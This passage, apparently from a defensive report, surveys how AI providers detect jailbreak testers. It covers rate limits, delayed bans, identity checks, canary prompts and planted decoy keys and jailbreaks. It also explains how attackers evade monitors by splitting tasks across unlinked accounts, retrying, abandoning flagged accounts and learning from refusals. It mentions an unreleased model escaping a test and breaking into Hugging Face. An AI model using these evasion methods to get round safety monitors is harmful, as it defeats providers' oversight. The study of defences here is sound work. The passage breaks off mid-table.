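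*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, is much less optimistic. It considers an attacker who sends each part of a task from a different account, with nothing connecting the accounts, and combines the answers elsewhere. Other people ask for the same parts for legitimate reasons. The provider would see the same requests from the same accounts whether they came from one attacker or several strangers, so no analysis of the text can tell the two situations apart.

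The provider can then stop the attack only by refusing innocent people as well. Suppose that a task has three parts, and that ten ordinary users ask for each part for every attacker who does. To be certain of stopping the task, the provider must refuse all 11 requests for one part, ten of which are innocent. In general, if the attacker gets one try at each part, the lowest achievable success rate is

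S = 1 − B/D

B is the average number of innocent requests the provider is willing to refuse, and D is the number it would have to refuse in order to stop every task. Here D is 10, so if B is 5, the provider can stop the attack half the time.

Retrying helps the attacker. If each request for a part gets through with probability a, an attacker who makes R independent attempts obtains that part with probability 1 − (1 − a)^R. At a = 50%, five attempts give a 97% chance.

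Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. No policy stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor let every attack through when set to stay within those limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

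A hypothetical monitor with information about who would combine the answers stopped every task without refusing any innocent requests. The defences therefore failed mainly because they lacked that information, which better language understanding would not have supplied. When ordinary users kept the same recognisable accounts and attackers used new ones, an ideal monitor could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests. That share rose to 17.5% when ordinary users also arrived on new accounts. Even when ordinary users kept their accounts, a second attempt raised the attacker's success from zero to 37%.

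These limits apply less strictly to jailbreak testing, because they depend on innocent people sending requests that look the same as the attacker's. Few innocent people send an elaborate story about suspended rules followed by a question that the model normally refuses, so such a prompt is evidence whichever account it comes from. The limits do apply to the simplest validation probes, such as a greeting, which anyone might send, and to payloads so mild that curious users ask the same things. In those cases the provider needs evidence from outside the text, such as payment records or a reliable form of identity.

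### The privacy cost of comparing users

To compare requests across accounts, a provider must store some data from all of its users, nearly all of whom are innocent. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and preferred to store compressed versions. Li and colleagues went further with Blacklight, which stores one-way hashes that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original picture. The operator deletes the hashes every day or two.

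Comparing the text of prompts involves a worse trade-off between detection and privacy. Hashes of short runs of words reveal little but miss thoroughly reworded prompts. Embeddings catch rewording because they preserve meaning, so they still show roughly what a person asked about after the provider has deleted the text. If the question was about an illness or a legal problem, the topic may be the most sensitive part.

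Deleting records quickly protects users, but it lets attackers avoid detection by spacing out their requests. It may also be unavoidable because memory is limited. One graphics processor in TwinGate's test system could hold about 6 million requests, or roughly an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. *TwinGate* reports that merging similar records allowed the memory to shrink to a quarter of the total traffic with little loss of accuracy, even when the parts of an attack arrived as far apart as possible, though performance declined noticeably at 15%. Merged records also reveal less about any one person.

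The review stage is more intrusive because a model reads requests from several customers together. Sabolić and colleagues also built a version in which one model summarises each request, and the model that judges the cluster sees only the summaries and figures such as the cluster's size and growth. This version still stopped the original form of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It limits what the judging model sees, and would limit what a human reviewer needed to see, but a model still has to read every request.

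Contracts may rule out some comparisons between accounts. If a bank keeps its records in its own cloud storage, as Anthropic plans to allow, a monitor there could link accounts belonging to the bank's employees. But to link an employee's account to an outsider's, the bank would have to let embeddings or some other trace of its requests leave its systems, which many such customers want to prevent.

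Stronger identity checks would reduce the need to compare what people write, but they would exclude some legitimate users and require everyone else to hand over different personal information. Pooled monitoring also makes mistakes harder to challenge. The customer who asked whether a novel ended happily was refused an answer because of activity on five strangers' accounts, and the bookshop couldn't fully explain the decision without revealing what those people wrote.

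## Rate limits, withheld feedback and account restrictions

Providers often suspect an account of testing jailbreaks before they have enough evidence to close it. In the meantime, they can slow the account down, reveal less about its failed requests or ask its owner for identification. These measures harm an honest user less than a wrongful ban would, so a provider can act sooner.

### Fixed quotas

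Many online services limit traffic with a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits to send a request, not the word fragments that models read. The bucket holds up to B tokens, the service adds r new ones a day, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, requests fail or have to wait. In t days, an account can therefore send at most

N = B + r t

With B = 100 and r = 1,000, an account could send 100 requests at once and then about one every 86 seconds.

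*Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI vendors offer, lists six quotas at OpenAI, including requests per minute, requests per day and the amount of text processed. A request that exceeds any of them fails. Anthropic limits how many requests an organisation can send per minute and how much text the model reads and writes for it. These quotas apply equally to jailbreak tests and other requests.

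The AI Security Institute's search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, that is 660 account-days, so 66 accounts could finish it in ten days. A limit of 100 a day would raise the total to 6,600 account-days but also shut out many ordinary businesses.

### Limits that react to flags

An *interactive rate limit* tightens when an account's requests are flagged and loosens when the flags stop. The provider might deduct extra tokens for a flagged request, lengthen the wait before the next one, or run an additional check. For example, if a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can run further checks before showing an answer that would normally appear word by word.

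Two simple rules show how much the design matters. Both start from 1,000 requests a day:

- *Surcharge:* a flagged request uses 100 tokens instead of one.
- *Halving:* each flag halves the daily limit. The limit doubles after every seven days without a flag, until it is back at 1,000.

*HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of AI agents, halves the number of simultaneous requests it allows when replies become too slow, then raises that number gradually. The method comes from the internet protocol TCP, which uses it to share network capacity among computers.

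A user who gets one flag a month loses 99 requests from a single day's allowance under the surcharge. Halving limits the same user to 500 requests a day for a week. Someone who sends 200 requests a month wouldn't notice either penalty.

Now suppose that every second request from a tester is flagged. Under halving, a new account can send 14 requests on the first day and six more over the next four. By then, ten flags have cut its limit to 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under one request a day. Each further flag adds a week's wait, which leaves about two requests a week. The whole search would trigger 330,000 flags and take 330,000 account-weeks, or more than 6,000 years of account time. Under the surcharge, the account could send about 20 requests a day, and the search would take about 33,000 account-days.

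Few attackers would wait that long. Under halving, each new account allows 20 requests in its first five days, so an attacker could instead open 33,000 accounts and abandon each one when it slows down. The attacker would need the same number if the provider closed every account at its tenth flag. Like a ban, the limit therefore stops a search only if new accounts are expensive.

Halving is also hard on busy customers. This table shows roughly how many requests a day an account could keep sending if it always used its full allowance:

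| Share of requests flagged | Fixed quota | Surcharge | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 950 | 200 |
| 0.35% | 1,000 | 740 | 30 |
| 10% (a toxicologist, say) | 1,000 | 90 | 1 |
| 50% (a tester) | 1,000 | 20 | 2 a week |

An account that sends 1,000 requests a day at a flag rate of 0.05% gets a flag every two days on average and rarely goes a week without one. Its limit keeps falling until the account gets only about one flag every ten days. The provider could avoid this by halving the limit only when the number of flags is surprisingly high for the account's volume, which the statistical tests for bursts measure.

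A provider could also let the limit recover after a number of unflagged requests instead of a number of days, but testers could then restore it by sending harmless requests. If 500 harmless requests cancelled one flag, recovery would cost 25 cents per flag at the 0.05 cents per query that the institute paid, or about $82,500 for the whole search. No published test appears to have measured how well any such limit works against a real search for a jailbreak.

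### What attackers learn from a refusal

If a search needs N queries and the attacker has A accounts that can each send L queries a day, it takes

T = N / (A L)

days. Rate limits lower L. Withholding feedback raises N, because the attacker needs more queries to learn the same amount. Doubling N delays the attacker exactly as much as halving L.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) argues that an accurate filter can help an attacker by checking each draft. In its example, a language model rewrote the prompt after every refusal. The filter rejected 88% of the harmful requests at the first step, but every successful search got past it by the fifth. These figures exclude failed searches, so they show how quickly successful attackers get past the filter, but not how often attackers succeed.

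If a provider reports every flag immediately, a tester loses only the query, and an honest user can reword the request or complain. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it withheld this feedback for one subject. If its safeguards detected requests about developing frontier language models, they made the answers less effective without telling the user. Within two days, after an outcry, Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as explaining that users can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives". It called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

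Keeping the safeguards hidden therefore meant that many honest users were not refused. But users flagged by mistake could have worked for days with poor answers and had no reason to appeal. Anthropic gave no figures for either effect in its statement.

### Delayed and random verdicts

A provider could instead delay suspicious answers. If a search has 1,000 steps and each depends on the result of the one before, a one-hour delay would stretch it to at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, however many accounts the attacker had. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) describes the natural response, which is to run several copies of a learning program and use one while the others wait for answers. This keeps the attacker's accounts busy, but each copy still learns no faster than the delay allows.

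Honest users would lose far more from such a delay. A programmer can put up with a few seconds, but a coding agent that stops for an hour whenever a request is wrongly flagged is of little use. The provider can't answer the request and withhold the verdict, because the answer shows that the request got through. Long delays are therefore more practical for account penalties than for replies.

Randomness makes individual verdicts less reliable. Aithal and Li (2022) tested it on image classifiers in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who sees only the classifier's label has to work with borderline images, because elsewhere a small change doesn't change the label. Aithal and Li therefore added random noise to the classifier's scores only when its confidence in its best guess was below a threshold.

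On ImageNet photographs, with a threshold of 30%, the success rate of attacks using only the label fell from 100% to 0%. Attacks using the full scores succeeded at most 8% of the time. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with up to five points when noise was added to every picture. There seems to be no equivalent test on a language model's safeguards.

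Such a test would be worth running, because the institute assumed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the classifier always gives the same text the same verdict. If the classifier reversed 30% of its borderline verdicts at random, an attacker would have to send a request 15 times and take the majority to be 95% sure of the true verdict. Repeating every query 15 times would increase the search from 660,000 queries to 9.9 million and trigger 15 times as many flags. A search that tolerates some wrong verdicts would need fewer queries. Sending 15 identical requests in a row would also be easy to detect.

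However, reversing verdicts in both directions means letting through some requests that the classifier would have blocked. A cautious provider would add only extra refusals, which gives much weaker protection. If it refused half of the borderline requests that would normally pass, a tester would need only two attempts on average to learn that such a request can pass. An honest user with a borderline question would get an answer one day and a refusal the next, with no way to work out why.

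*Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, mentions another use of randomness. In a 2023 test, a system randomly chose which of several language models would answer, and the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%. However, honest users get answers of varying quality, and the provider has to run several models that are all good enough.

### Banning in batches

Online game companies have the most experience with delayed penalties. Jose Chavez, in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, explains why the games company Riot doesn't always ban cheaters as soon as it detects them. If it did, cheat makers could repeatedly change one feature, open a new account and see whether Riot banned it, and they would soon learn what had given them away. Another games company, Valve, marks an account as soon as its system detects a cheat, but the player finds out only after a variable delay, often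 of several days, according to the Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*.

The delay means that other players face cheaters in some matches. In League of Legends, another Riot game, cheaters used to play more than 45 games before a ban. In */dev*, Riot developer mirageofpenguins reports that a new detection system cut this to fewer than ten and that most of the remaining delay is deliberate. Riot hasn't published a comparison of delayed and immediate bans, so the benefit of delaying them remains unmeasured.

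There seem to be no figures of either kind for AI models. A delayed ban would deprive a tester of less feedback than it does a cheat maker, because the tester still sees which requests the classifier blocks. The delay does hide which behaviour exposed the account. This matters most for detection methods the tester can't see, such as linking accounts by the similarity of their requests.

Delay is also more dangerous for an AI provider. Riot is building a feature that gives back the ranking points players lost to a cheater, but a provider can't take back instructions for making a weapon. Batching bans is therefore safer while the tester is still failing. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it decides that a user has committed a bannable offence.

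Banning accounts in batches creates a further problem for honest users, because many people appeal at once and a detection error is hard to tell from a successful sweep. After one wave of Valve bans hit players who said they were innocent, PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* could not establish whether a bug or an improved detector had caused the bans.

### Answering from a weaker model

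When a classifier flags a request, the provider can pass it to a less capable model. Fable 5 launched with such safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that flagged biology, chemistry and AI-development requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of rerouting them. OpenAI also reroutes flagged requests in Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the request log shows which model replied.

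The tester loses the stronger model's answer but still learns that the attempt triggered the classifier. An honest user gets some help instead of none, though it may not be good enough for difficult work. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else in the model's input, so text that the user never typed can trigger the fallback. Neither company has published how much fallback slows a search for a jailbreak.

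Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, AI development and *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers), the areas that Anthropic says had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. Limiting the charge in this way spares most honest users from paying for the classifier's mistakes, but at the prices the institute paid, a fee per query wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

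### From warning to closure

OpenAI publishes a fairly detailed sequence of penalties. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but it also lets a tester keep learning from the classifier.

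OpenAI sends warnings and has a person review the case before it temporarily suspends an individual user of a customer's application for suspicious cybersecurity activity. It also lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a reason for an account warning, and says continued violations can lead to permanent closure.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that takes the steps in a different order. It temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. If a case is egregious enough, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

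Temporary suspensions harm honest users less than permanent bans do, but they let an attacker reuse accounts. Suppose every account gets a seven-day suspension at its tenth flag. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could send 20,000 queries per round and finish the 660,000-query search in 33 rounds, or less than eight months. With permanent bans, the same search would need 33,000 accounts.

Human review is expensive but may be affordable. In the earlier example of a provider with ten million accounts, the sequential test raised an alarm on about 7,200 accounts, of which only 95 belonged to testers. Suspending all of them for a week would deprive honest users of about 50,000 days of access. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per account, checking them first would take 1,200 hours, or a week's work for 30 people. OpenAI says its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over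 time, because automated systems can miss intent. But a reviewer can't always tell from the text whether someone has permission to attack a system.

### Identity checks

Bans and limits depend on new accounts being hard to get, and an identity check is one way to make them harder to get. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from signing up for their applications again.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. Users must provide a physical government document and sometimes a selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic says it can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't store copies. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a change to Anthropic's privacy policy, due to take effect on 8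 July. Under the change, users whose accounts look fraudulent may get the chance to appeal by proving their identity, instead of being suspended or banned immediately.

Checking identity only after an account is flagged helps honest users more than it hinders testers. Someone with one account has good reason to show a passport to keep it, but an attacker with thousands can abandon the flagged account and open another as easily as before. To make every account harder to get, the provider has to check identity at sign-up or before granting access to its most capable models, which means asking everyone for documents, including the great majority who never draw suspicion.

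### Security staff who look like attackers

Security researchers, red teams and bug-bounty hunters suffer most from these measures, because their normal work looks like an attacker's.

Anthropic's 2026 framework for Fable's cyber safeguards explains why so many of their requests draw flags. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two, which cover ransomware and most professional attack testing. It also blocks many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, wrote that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

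A flag from the safety margin is weak evidence against an account, because the provider set the margin knowing that most requests in it would be harmless. An interactive limit should therefore tighten much less after a flag for a network scan than after one for ransomware. The framework doesn't cover how Anthropic weighs flags when it restricts accounts.

Defenders object that they lose time when they most need it. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. The commercial model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help with the forensic work, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco advises security teams to track refusals and have a second model ready.

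Smaller teams have similar complaints. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to handing over a passport and waiting for approval to protect the product, and used an open model instead. Both cases suggest that strict safeguards can drive legitimate users to models without them, though neither shows how often this happens.

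### Verified access

The providers' main answer is to relax the safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
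| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must show a government ID, and organisations must give their registration details. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

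The programme answers part of the engineer's complaint, since two days is a short wait for planned work. That is too long during a break-in, so security teams have to apply in advance. Independent penetration testers can't get Red Team Access, and most members have to let Anthropic keep their data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a toxicologist. For biology, Anthropic retrained its classifier in August 2026 to trigger on far fewer harmless requests.

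OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, and its stronger tier, Daybreak Red, needs a separate approval. OpenAI expects individual members to prove their identity and protect their accounts with hardware security keys, and it warns that approval isn't automatic. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing the identity check but not getting access, although Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person instantly. Users in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had already been approved, but lost access in August and couldn't verify again. These posts give only the users' side and don't establish how common the problem is, but they show that a fault in the verification system can stop legitimate work.

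People who test Claude's own safeguards need something different. Anthropic invites them to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. It plans to rate each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
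- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak rates CJS-0 if it adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. That jailbreak would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but it rates CJS-0 now that every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale only grades jailbreaks, so it doesn't protect the accounts of the researchers who find them. Researchers usually ask for a *safe harbour*, a promise that a company won't punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Anthropic invites reports in its announcement but doesn't make this promise there, so it would have to come from the HackerOne programme's terms. Without a safe harbour, a researcher could lose their account to burst detection before finding anything to report.

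### Appeals

OpenAI tells users to appeal through the link in the email that announces a warning, suspension or closure, and provides a separate form for people who can't find it. However, *False Positive Account Deactivation* reports that the message contained no appeal link, only a general instruction to contact the help centre. The user was still waiting after sending screen recordings as evidence. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 describes getting a warning after what the user called normal web design work. According to a reply, an automated detector might have mistaken the work for misuse, but only a manual review could confirm the cause.

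Appeals also depend on the provider being able to reverse its decision. When OpenAI suspends access over cybersecurity, a successful appeal can end the seven-day suspension early. But when it blocks one user of a third-party application for a clear violation, it blocks that user's identifier, which OpenAI says it can't currently unblock.

Riot publishes some of the figures that would help outsiders judge an appeals process. In League of Legends, it overturned fewer than one ban in 10,000 because of detector errors, and those players waited less than 72 hours on average, according to mirageofpenguins. Chavez reports that Riot eventually reverses far more of its Valorant cheating bans, 4%, because someone else had taken over the account. AI providers face the same problem with stolen keys.

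## Canary prompts and honeytokens

Disputed bans are hard to settle because honest users and jailbreak testers can leave very similar records. A provider can get clearer evidence by deciding in advance what to look for. It can watch for questions that testers often reuse, rerun a suspicious prompt with its own payloads, or plant a string that nobody has a legitimate reason to send.

| Method | What the defender prepares | What triggers it | What a trigger shows |
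|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for known questions | A list of common test questions | A request matches the list | Someone sent a common test question, for whatever reason |
| Replay test | Harmful requests that the model normally refuses | The model answers them inside a suspected exploit | The exploit works with several payloads |
| Planted jailbreak or credential | A fake left where people look for real ones | Someone sends or uses the fake | Someone found it and tried it |
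| Secret string in a system prompt | A random string among an application's hidden instructions | The string appears in an answer | The model has revealed part of its instructions |

### Known test questions

GreyNoise advises operators to set alerts for the questions that scanners repeatedly sent to its honeypots, such as "How many states are there in the United States?" Ordinary users ask such questions too, so a match is stronger evidence of scanning when it comes with rapid requests to many different models, which GreyNoise also suggests watching for.

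Public collections of harmful requests give defenders a much longer list. Piet and colleagues drew more than 3,900 payloads from such collections for their data set. If a tester borrows a payload from one of them, the provider may already have it on file. The provider can then search for accounts that sent the payload alone and later put it inside a longer text, as a careful tester would. But safety researchers use the same collections in the same way, so the provider can't use a match to tell the two groups apart.

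Exact matching misses small changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character marker in its files and also looks for near-copies of it. It measures

similarity = 1 − d/m

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, and m is the length of the longer text. A similarity of 0.85 or more counts as a match, which allows about four edits.

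This works for a random marker but less well for ordinary language. The question about the United States has 47 characters, so the same rule would allow seven edits. It would miss the question if someone replaced "United States" with "US", which takes 11 edits, but it would match "How many states are there in the United Nations?", which takes about five.

A provider can instead compare prompts by meaning. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested several detection tools on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 11,000 that had got GPT-3.5 to reveal an application's hidden instructions. One tool, which compared each prompt's embedding with a store of known attacks, caught 87.5% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 0.7%. It caught 71.8% of direct requests in disguised spelling, and 99.7% after the researchers added disguised examples to the store. A list of suspicious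 phrases caught only 24.8% of the attacks, since most didn't contain those phrases and some used synonyms.

### Replaying a suspected jailbreak

With a replay test, the defender can check a prompt that resembles nothing on file. In the bookshop example, the defender would keep the customer's story about the staff quiz, replace the question about the colonel with questions about other novels, and see whether the chatbot gives away their endings too. Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring tool does this in four steps:

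1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. The test continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the payload, which it did correctly 95% of the time.
3. The tool puts ten other harmful requests into the exploit, one at a time, and sends each to Mistral 7B, a small open model.
4. The moderation tool sorts the new answers by type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If they cover at least five types, the tool reports a jailbreak.

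Each of the ten payloads asks for a different type of harm, because a model given a long prompt, or one written for a single purpose, may ignore the new payload and answer the original question again. If that happened with all ten payloads, the tool would count the ten harmful answers as one, since they would all be of the same type. The researchers also chose payloads that Mistral refused on their own but answered inside well-known jailbreaks, as a careful attacker would.

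They ran the tool on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from 2023, and compared it with the detector they retrained every week on its own verdicts. They also tested both on jailbreaks generated by two programs, AutoDAN and GCG, whose output was not in the training data. The detection rates for these programs count only jailbreaks that produced harmful answers.

| | Replay test | Weekly retrained detector |
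|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from 2023 missed, at a 1% false positive rate | 4.1% of those that worked | 0.2% of all attempts |
| AutoDAN jailbreaks caught | 51% | 10% |
| GCG jailbreaks caught | 79% | 14% |

The retrained detector was much better at recognising familiar jailbreaks, and the replay test was better at finding new kinds. Using both raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In a data set of this size, that means roughly four more jailbreaks caught and 20 more ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. The trade looks poor on these figures, but the benefit would be larger while a new technique was spreading. Analysts could also add what the replay test finds to the detector's training data.

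The replay test has a serious gap for catching jailbreak tests because it examines only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. Most of a tester's attempts fail, and when the researchers counted failed jailbreaks as well, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 4.1% to 18.5%. A successful test with a mild payload can also escape, since the answer may not look harmful enough to pass the first step. Piet and colleagues argue that a widely used jailbreak will eventually appear with a more serious payload. That helps less if one careful attacker keeps the jailbreak private, because the serious payload may be the real attack.

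Skipping the first step would close part of the gap but require many more requests to the small model. In the researchers' data, the moderation tool flagged Mistral's answers to about 6% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would have to replay 60,000 prompts, which would take 600,000 extra requests to the small model. Replaying every prompt would take ten million requests. Even with the first step, a 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 mistaken reports a day. The researchers therefore suggest using the tool to bring possible new threats to analysts, not to retrain detectors automatically.

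The result also depends on which model receives the replayed prompts. Mistral sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, which caused false alarms. Some very long jailbreaks nearly filled its context window, so it gave little or no answer. A provider could replay prompts on its own guarded model to test directly whether they defeat its safeguards. The provider could also rerun a fixed set of saved jailbreaks after every update to check that they still fail.

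### Honeywords and other traps for intruders

Planted jailbreaks would be a new use of decoys, which intelligence agencies have long used to detect leaks. Companies plant false credit card numbers for the same purpose. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner formalised the concept of honeytokens and described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

Honeytokens work best when an intruder can't easily avoid them. In an experiment in *WiP* (2024), students played bankers who could earn more by improperly referring loan customers to an outside lender. When fake requests made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected every loan the students referred outside.

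Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed a trap of this kind for password files in *Honeywords*. Websites normally store a hash of each password. A thief who steals the file can guess passwords until one produces the right hash, then log in as that user. In their scheme, the site stores k hashes for each user, one from the real password and the rest from false ones called *honeywords*. A separate server, the *honeychecker*, stores only the position of the real password in each user's list. If someone tries to log in with a honeyword, its position doesn't match and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

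With the recommended k of 20, a thief who can't tell the passwords apart has a 5% (1/k) chance of choosing the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. A much weaker trap would still be useful against someone who breaks into many accounts. If each login had a 25% chance of raising an alarm, ten logins would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of raising at least one.

The false passwords have to be convincing. Let U(x) be the probability that a user would choose password x, and G(x) the probability that the honeyword generator would produce it. The thief's best choice is the password with the highest value of

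R(x) = U(x)/G(x)

A real password such as "57*flavors" stands out if the decoys end in random letters. Similarly, experienced testers would avoid a planted jailbreak that no real attacker would have written.

Honeywords can also cause false alarms. A user might mistype a password and hit a honeyword, although Juels and Rivest describe ways to make this unlikely. Someone who knows the real password might also enter a honeyword deliberately to fake a theft of the password file. If the honeywords differ from the password only in two digits, a single guess has about a 19% chance of hitting one. With three random digits, the chance falls to about 2%. Juels and Rivest warn against drastic automatic responses, such as making every user change their password after one alarm.

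### Planted keys

Several groups have published trials of planted credentials. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) describes leaving fake keys for Amazon's cloud service in the code of a shopping website and on GitHub, where programmers share code. Someone tried the website key after three days. The GitHub key set off alerts within minutes, and so many followed that Pack turned them off. One company triggered almost all of the alerts. Security firms and researchers also scan for leaked keys, so using a leaked key doesn't prove bad intent.

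The security company Entro left working keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that thieves first tried to use them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the earliest. The thieves began by checking the account's spending and which AI models it could use, then tried hundreds of times to run the models. Entro had set the keys' permissions so that none of these attempts could produce an answer.

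Permiso, another security company, went further and let the thieves use the models. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that somebody took Permiso's key from GitHub within minutes and used it to power a sexual role-play service. The service made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days and got past the models' safeguards with common jailbreaks. Permiso had turned on full logging, so it could read the prompts and answers. A provider could use such logs to find exploits that attackers actually use and add them to its list of known prompts.

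But Permiso's trap also supplied a criminal service, and some of the conversations involved the sexual abuse of children. The experiment cost $3,500, or less than five cents a request. Entro's restricted keys avoided that harm but couldn't show which jailbreaks worked. A provider could combine the two approaches by recording the prompts and blocking the answers, though thieves would soon notice that the key was useless.

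The platform can also interfere with the trap. SC Media reports that Amazon spotted Permiso's key and warned the company on the day the key went online in June 2024. Amazon restricted the key on 1 August, but the restrictions didn't cover its AI models, and the account kept access to them until 6 August. Amazon has since extended the restrictions to its AI service, so an exposed key should now lose access to the models sooner.

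### Planted jailbreaks

An AI provider could write a convincing jailbreak with distinctive wording, post it where people exchange jailbreaks, and watch for accounts that send it. The jailbreak wouldn't have to work, because a single attempt would reveal the account. When someone uses a stolen decoy cloud key, by contrast, the defender usually learns only an IP address, which may belong to a VPN.

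There seems to be no published trial of planted jailbreak prompts, so the share of testers who would try one is unknown. In the closest work, defenders plant text for an attacker's AI agent to read. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes honeytokens designed to lure and expose such agents. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers have since late 2024 been building honeypots with instructions meant to make an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) covers "context bombing", in which the planted text contains a request so clearly forbidden that the attacker's model shuts down. Unlike these methods, which work on software that reads and obeys text, a planted jailbreak would depend on somebody choosing to use it.

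Piet and colleagues found 76 suitable exploits on the JailbreakChat website in 2023, which gives a rough idea of the odds that a tester would try a planted fake. If a provider had added one fake, a tester picking prompts at random would have had a one in 77 chance of choosing it on each pick, and about a 12% chance over ten picks. But most visitors probably used popular prompts, and users could vote down those that didn't work, so a useless fake would soon have sunk to the bottom of the page. To keep it near the top, the provider would have had to return decoy answers that made it appear to work.

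### How much a hit proves

The value of a hit depends mainly on how many innocent people send the planted string. Suppose that

- one account in 100,000 belongs to a tester;
- one tester in 50 tries the planted jailbreak;
- one ordinary user in a million pastes it out of curiosity.

All three numbers are assumptions. Let π be the share of accounts that belong to testers, s the share of testers who send the string, and c the share of ordinary users who do. Bayes' theorem then gives

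P(tester | hit) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)c)

On a service with ten million accounts and 100 testers, two of the testers and ten of the other users send the string. A hit therefore has a 2/12, or 17%, chance of coming from a tester. The table compares this with a string that far fewer people send out of curiosity.

| Ordinary users who send the string | Hits from testers | Hits from ordinary users | Chance that a hit comes from a tester |
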